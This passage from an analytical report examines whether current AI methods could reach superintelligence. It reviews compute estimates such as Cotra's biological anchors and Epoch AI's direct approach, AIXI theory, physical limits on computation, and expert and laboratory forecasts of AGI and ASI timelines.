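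A computer with enough compute would still need the right program. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, although a better design might need fewer. Someone with that many bricks would still have to work out how to build the bridge.

Developers can find a program by training a network, but training takes far more compute than running the result. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, and that total leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as those 30 years, yet three months after its release, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5%. Either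 the brain does much more than 10^15 FLOP per second, or current training methods use compute much less efficiently than a brain does.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to include the compute needed to find the program. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is probably easier to build than DeepMind's version of ASI.

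The forecast uses six reference points, called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP given above. Cotra raised that figure about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more data than people do, and then ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford.

Three other anchors assume a neural network that uses about ten times as much compute as a brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network's behaviour helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a long project might take months or years for each example. Lengthening the horizon from seconds to years multiplies the training compute by five or six powers of ten. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about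 750 million.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm that performs 10^4 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

The table gives the middle estimate for each anchor, mostly from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

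| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Multiple of the one-gigawatt run |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 25,000 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 250,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 7.5 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 2.5 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 25 trillion |

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

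The last column overstates how far away these figures are, because algorithms have improved since 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year, the one-gigawatt run is equivalent to about 3×10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. If it has grown sixfold a year, the higher estimate, the figure is about 2×10^32. The run is far beyond the lifetime anchor on both estimates, but it reaches the short-horizon anchor only on the higher one. Grok 4 had already passed the lifetime anchor on either estimate, and nothing like an industrial revolution followed. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest, as Cotra expected.

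### How the forecast has fared

In 2020 Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which now looks late to most forecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that most of the reasoning was sound and that one number caused most of the error. Cotra predicted fairly accurately how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. But the forecast had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%. Cotra had based the estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that this part of the model had received the least attention.

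Once the other differences are included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. According to Alexander, John Crox put the newer growth rates into a later version of the model and got 2030 as the date for AGI. The correction is uncertain, since Patel and Han's small experiments found that efficiency grew less than twofold a year.

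*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the method was unsound from the start. It argues that averaging several guesses helps only if each is connected to the thing being estimated, and that the number of worms in the prehistoric sea has no bearing on how to train a neural network. It also points out that longer reasoning has sped up progress in a way the model did not include. Alexander argues in the method's defence that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the date. That is true of the median, but it doesn't make the middle anchors any better justified. The forecast's more lasting contribution was to show how strongly the date depends on growth in effective compute, whichever anchor one chooses.

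Cotra has since revised the forecast more than once. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra lowered the bar for transformative AI to automating most AI research, because that could quickly lead to the rest of what the earlier bar required. This made short horizons seem more plausible, since code is plentiful and models can get quick feedback on it. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

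In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best models would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. A model released in February already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of about a working week falls between Cotra's two time-horizon predictions, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

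### From loss to tasks of a given length

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which estimates, without using biology, how much compute a model would need before nobody could tell its work from a person's. If a model can write a scientific paper that an expert judge cannot distinguish from a human one, it can presumably do the work that goes into the paper.

The method works because loss measures how easy a model is to tell from a human writer. Suppose that L is the model's loss and E is the lowest achievable loss on human text. An ideal judge, who knew both sets of probabilities exactly, would on average gain L − E units of evidence per token. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3 units, so the number of tokens required is roughly:

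K = 2.3 / (L − E)

The refitted scaling law for web text predicts a gap of about 0.03 for the one-gigawatt run. At that gap, an ideal judge would catch the model after 77 tokens, or a short paragraph. To write a 10,000-token paper without being caught, the model would need a gap of 0.00023. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the gap, so by this formula the model would need roughly 2×10^39 FLOP.

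Real judges are much worse than the ideal one. If an expert needs ten times as much text as the ideal judge to spot the model, the compute requirement falls to about 6×10^33 FLOP. If the expert needs a hundred times as much, it falls to between 10^28 and 2×10^28 FLOP, about four times the one-gigawatt run. Nobody has measured this factor for expert work, and the compute requirement changes by eleven powers of ten over the factor's plausible range.

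The direct approach is best understood as giving an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level work, because a model may do useful research without writing like a person, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without changing the base model's loss, as o3 showed. The method cannot be used to estimate how much more compute a superintelligence would take, since even a perfect imitation of human papers would be only as good as human papers.

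More recent forecasts often start from measured task lengths instead of loss. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. This method has the advantage of using tasks that AI systems have attempted, but the forecaster still has to choose how long a task the AI must be able to complete, and METR's tasks cover little outside software.

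### An ideal agent that nobody can build

Theorists have approached the question from the other end, by asking what the most intelligent possible system would be like. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the co-authors of DeepMind's report on ASI, define intelligence as an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

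Each μ is an environment, which includes both how a world behaves and what earns reward in it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million.

If only two environments existed, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other would score about 0.106. An agent that earned 0.4 and 1.0 would score about 0.081, even though its total reward is higher.

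Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. If it sees 1, 3, 5, 7, it will mostly expect 9, because "odd numbers" takes a shorter program than "odd numbers up to 7, then 100". It needs no separate instruction to explore, since it will try an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to increase its reward later. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment, because the score is a weighted average over all of them.

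No computer can run AIXI. It would have to work out which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. Approximations are possible, but the simplest ones need far too much compute because every extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to test. Even if it tested one program per operation, the one-gigawatt run would only get through all programs of up to about 90 bits, roughly the length of an 11-letter word.

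Genewein and colleagues argue that today's training may be a much better approximation of AIXI. Most of AIXI's difficulty is in prediction, and researchers have shown that a system with a good enough predictor needs relatively little else to act well. Pretraining a large network to lower its loss on varied data is in effect a search for a general predictor. Developers can then add planning by having the model search through possible actions or by using reinforcement learning. With a large enough network, enough varied data and a good enough training algorithm, this method could in principle keep getting closer to AIXI.

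The theory contains no fundamental reason for text prediction to stop at human level, so the argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks there must be one. But it doesn't show how quickly a real network improves. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and compute, so further progress could still become too expensive as soon as next year. Internet text is also a narrow sample of all computable environments, and training may never find the parameters that would predict best. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

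The measure itself is open to question too. Most computable environments have nothing to do with human life, so one system could be more useful to people than another and still score lower. AIXI also cannot treat itself as part of the world it is reasoning about, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem.

### The limits on any superintelligence

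An ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limit, but note that these rarely settle whether an ASI could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing. Most of the limits from basic physics are too distant to matter soon, and the supply of electricity is a much nearer constraint. The one-gigawatt site, for example, uses about 2×10^-12 joules per useful operation. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum energy under Landauer's principle is about 3×10^-18 joules, some 700,000 times less. At the recent rate of improvement in computing per watt, chips would take about 40 years to reach that minimum.

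The speed of light already affects how engineers lay out training runs. It would also slow a superintelligence spread around the planet, because a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes about 0.2 seconds through optical fibre. For an agent working at 100 times human speed, that is like a 20-second wait for a person. The delay would hardly affect agents that rarely need to exchange messages, such as those in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

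For some problems, a small increase in size can cancel out a large increase in computing power. Finding the best combination of 100 yes-or-no choices by trying them all means checking about 10^30 combinations. At one check per operation, the one-gigawatt site would take 80 years. A hundred times as many chips would cut that to ten months, but adding seven more choices would raise it to about a century.

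Clever methods can often avoid such a search, but mathematicians have proved that some problems, including perfect play in chess on ever-larger boards, have no efficient general solution. For many other problems, people have only assumed that none exists. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In practice, a good approximate answer is usually enough. AlphaZero easily beats people at chess without playing perfectly. The lack of an efficient solution matters most where someone has deliberately made a problem hard, as in encryption. Logic also sets limits, such as Turing's result and Gödel's proof that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These seem even less likely to keep machines from outperforming people, because people face them too.

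Chaotic systems such as the weather are more of an obstacle, because a tiny error in today's measurements grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, since errors at small scales grow faster. An ASI might forecast the weather better than anyone does now, but it could not say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year. Economies and societies may be at least as hard to predict, and people would also react to the predictions.

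The time that experiments and construction take is the limit most likely to matter in practice. Under DeepMind's standard, an ASI would have to finish ten years of expert work in perhaps one year. If experts would spend two of those ten years waiting for experiments, even a system that thought instantly would need two years unless it shortened the wait. It could choose better experiments, run many at once and replace some with simulations. Simulations work well where scientists already know the rules precisely, as in much of engineering, but nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial.

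## Why explainers and experts leave the question open

Estimates of compute and the known limits on computation do not settle whether present methods can reach ASI, and most writers for a general audience leave the question open. Their reasons differ, and some are now out of date.

### Accounts for general readers

In IBM's explainer on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Mucci and Stryker (2023) call ASI hypothetical and argue that computing power alone isn't enough to build it. They list technologies that must develop further first, such as models that handle images and sound as well as text, more complex neural networks, brain-like chips and software that AI writes without human help. Some of this has since happened, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. They also describe current AI as narrow software that cannot learn new skills and relies on pre-programmed algorithms,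 a description that did not fit ChatGPT well even in 2023.

Elsewhere IBM has published more definite opinions on both sides. In IBM's *AI superintelligence*, Brent Smolinski, an IBM vice-president, calls talk that superintelligence is approaching "totally exaggerated". An expert in IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* calls superintelligence "a design question".

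Some explainers rely on old or mistaken premises. Discover Magazine's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* cites a 2018 survey, which is too early to show much about researchers' views of large language models. The business site Verdict says the basic algorithm has hardly changed since 2017 and only the amount of data has grown. Most models do still use the transformer, which dates from that year, but much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than more data.

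Writers who take ASI more seriously usually argue from trends. AISafety.info, an educational project, attributes recent progress largely to rapidly growing resources, including spending that rises 2.6-fold a year. This explains how models got this far, but doesn't show whether the same growth leads to superintelligence. In a March 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Benjamin Todd predicted more specifically that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agents would all keep working through 2028, with a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he judged that all four had kept working so far (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

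On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question "But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?" with "It isn't clear." They say minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or might produce AI that can design better AI. If not, they expect researchers to find what is missing, as happened with image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016. This is a reasonable argument that researchers tend to overcome obstacles, but it gives little indication of when they will. It also relies only on obstacles that have already been overcome, and most of the field had abandoned neural networks for years before those successes.

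Yudkowsky and Soares can leave the question open because they want governments to act before anyone knows the answer. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a milder version of this point to Fortune (2025), saying that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would put some time into planning for it.

### What the surveys asked

Sceptics often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

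Journalists described the survey question more narrowly than it was worded. TechSpot said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models. The original question, which was about AGI rather than ASI, covers every current approach without listing any. A respondent who thought AGI needed only today's methods plus a better memory could reasonably have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that most respondents doubted scaling alone would lead to AGI, but weak evidence of what they thought about scaling combined with other additions.

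According to The Decoder, the AAAI report's panel of 24 researchers also found that current systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a human-like memory for events. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but have improved much less at retaining what they learn. Developers have also added so much to their methods since the survey that even the arrival of AGI might not prove the 76% wrong.

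In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) asked about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI had to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

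The assumption makes the dates look earlier than the panel's full view. Experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying by 80% gives:

by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%  by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%  by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, though combining medians this way is only approximate. The question was also about what panellists would agree on, and they might not agree until years after the technology arrives. Such wording is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question that asked forecasters to predict the panel's opinion, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

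The wording of a survey question can change experts' forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the chance that every occupation would be fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a 69-year gap is hard to justify.

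### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, until 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026.

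Predictions about the wider economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd considers correct. The largest misses were on work with answers that are easy to check. The surveys' dates seem somewhat too late, but the errors in mathematics are a poor guide to how late they are for other kinds of work.

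Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that several were moving their dates later. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk, attributed this to AI's uneven performance. On 5 November, METR reported that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled since late 2025, and many forecasters moved their dates earlier.

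*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI around 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel suggested that AI could automate most intellectual work by 2040 or much sooner if scaling worked, but would otherwise take much longer.

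The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this estimate relies too heavily on METR's report on how quickly AI is helping to build better AI. Many people who expect slower progress accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly become superhuman at everything else, since data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments caused part of the acceleration in AI progress.

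Tadepalli's main objection is convincing. A faster research loop makes early superintelligence more likely, but how much more likely depends on an untested assumption.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
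| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Tadepalli | November 2026 | AI matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |

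### Laboratory leaders and their interests

People at the laboratories generally expect much faster progress than survey respondents do. In July 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan were among 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow it. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that laboratories were very close to AI that could surpass the best people by almost any measure of intelligence.

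Leaders of AI laboratories still disagree about whether current methods are enough. Amodei expects AI to surpass people if the existing trend continues, while Hassabis thinks even AGI may need one or two big new ideas.

These people work for companies that need investors to pay for data centres, and a belief that superintelligence is near helps to attract the money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* bases its criticism on this incentive. It argues that companies keep saying AGI is months or weeks away, and that the promise distorts debates about how AI already affects society. It rejects the idea that progress is inevitable, but doesn't estimate when superintelligence might arrive. Its criticism of how companies use the idea of AGI may well be fair, but the claim that superintelligence is near could still be true even though it serves their interests.

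Journalists often rely on experts who have a commercial interest in the question. The expert in Live Science's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* is Tim Rocktäschel, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, though he gave his personal opinion. Critics of language models can have commercial interests too. LeCun, Silver and Sutton have all founded companies that would benefit if those models fell short.

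A better test is to compare what people predicted with what happened. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Their short-term forecasts therefore deserve some trust, but nobody has a track record in forecasting superintelligence. The signatories' request for ways to slow down is hard to explain as advertising alone.

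### Which reasons still hold

The idea that progress has already stalled is no longer a reason to leave the question open. Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that the history of machine learning is full of short-lived trends, and mentioned Altman's remark that OpenAI might not start training its next model for some time. TechSpot's article on the AAAI survey reported that researchers saw diminishing returns from investment in larger models. But the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published show pretraining speeding up in 2026, although the trend could still end, as Carnegie warned.

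Differences in definition still cause confusion, but writers could avoid much of it by stating which milestone they mean. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, a United Nations agency, sets Google co-founder Sergey Brin's target of AGI before 2030 beside a survey estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of this gap of almost 20 years comes from comparing two different milestones, but readers may take all of it as disagreement. None of the forecasts in the table uses DeepMind's definition of ASI, which is more demanding than any of their milestones.

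The changing meaning of "the current approach" is partly a problem of wording and partly a real one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. But the optimists it describes also expect incremental improvements to the architecture, so part of the dispute is over what counts as incremental. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues that developers should rely less on enlarging single models and more on systems of agents, which the leading companies already build.

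Current AI systems might be unable either to reach AGI or to invent designs that could. If so, using them to automate AI research would not lead to AGI either. Tests of research ideas generated by AI have so far provided little evidence either way.

Secrecy still matters, though less than it did before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report. According to Croxton, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Naam said METR's conclusions were too hard to verify. Full publication would help outsiders judge how much AI is speeding up research, but not whether present methods can reach ASI, which the laboratories don't know either.

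The most serious reason is that no theory connects loss, which developers can forecast, with the abilities they want to know about. Tests only partly make up for this. In the AAAI (2025) survey, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was impeding research, and 40% named a lack of suitable methods as the biggest challenge in evaluation. Benchmarks have improved since then, but no test can yet show whether a system could outperform a large organisation of experts over ten years of work.
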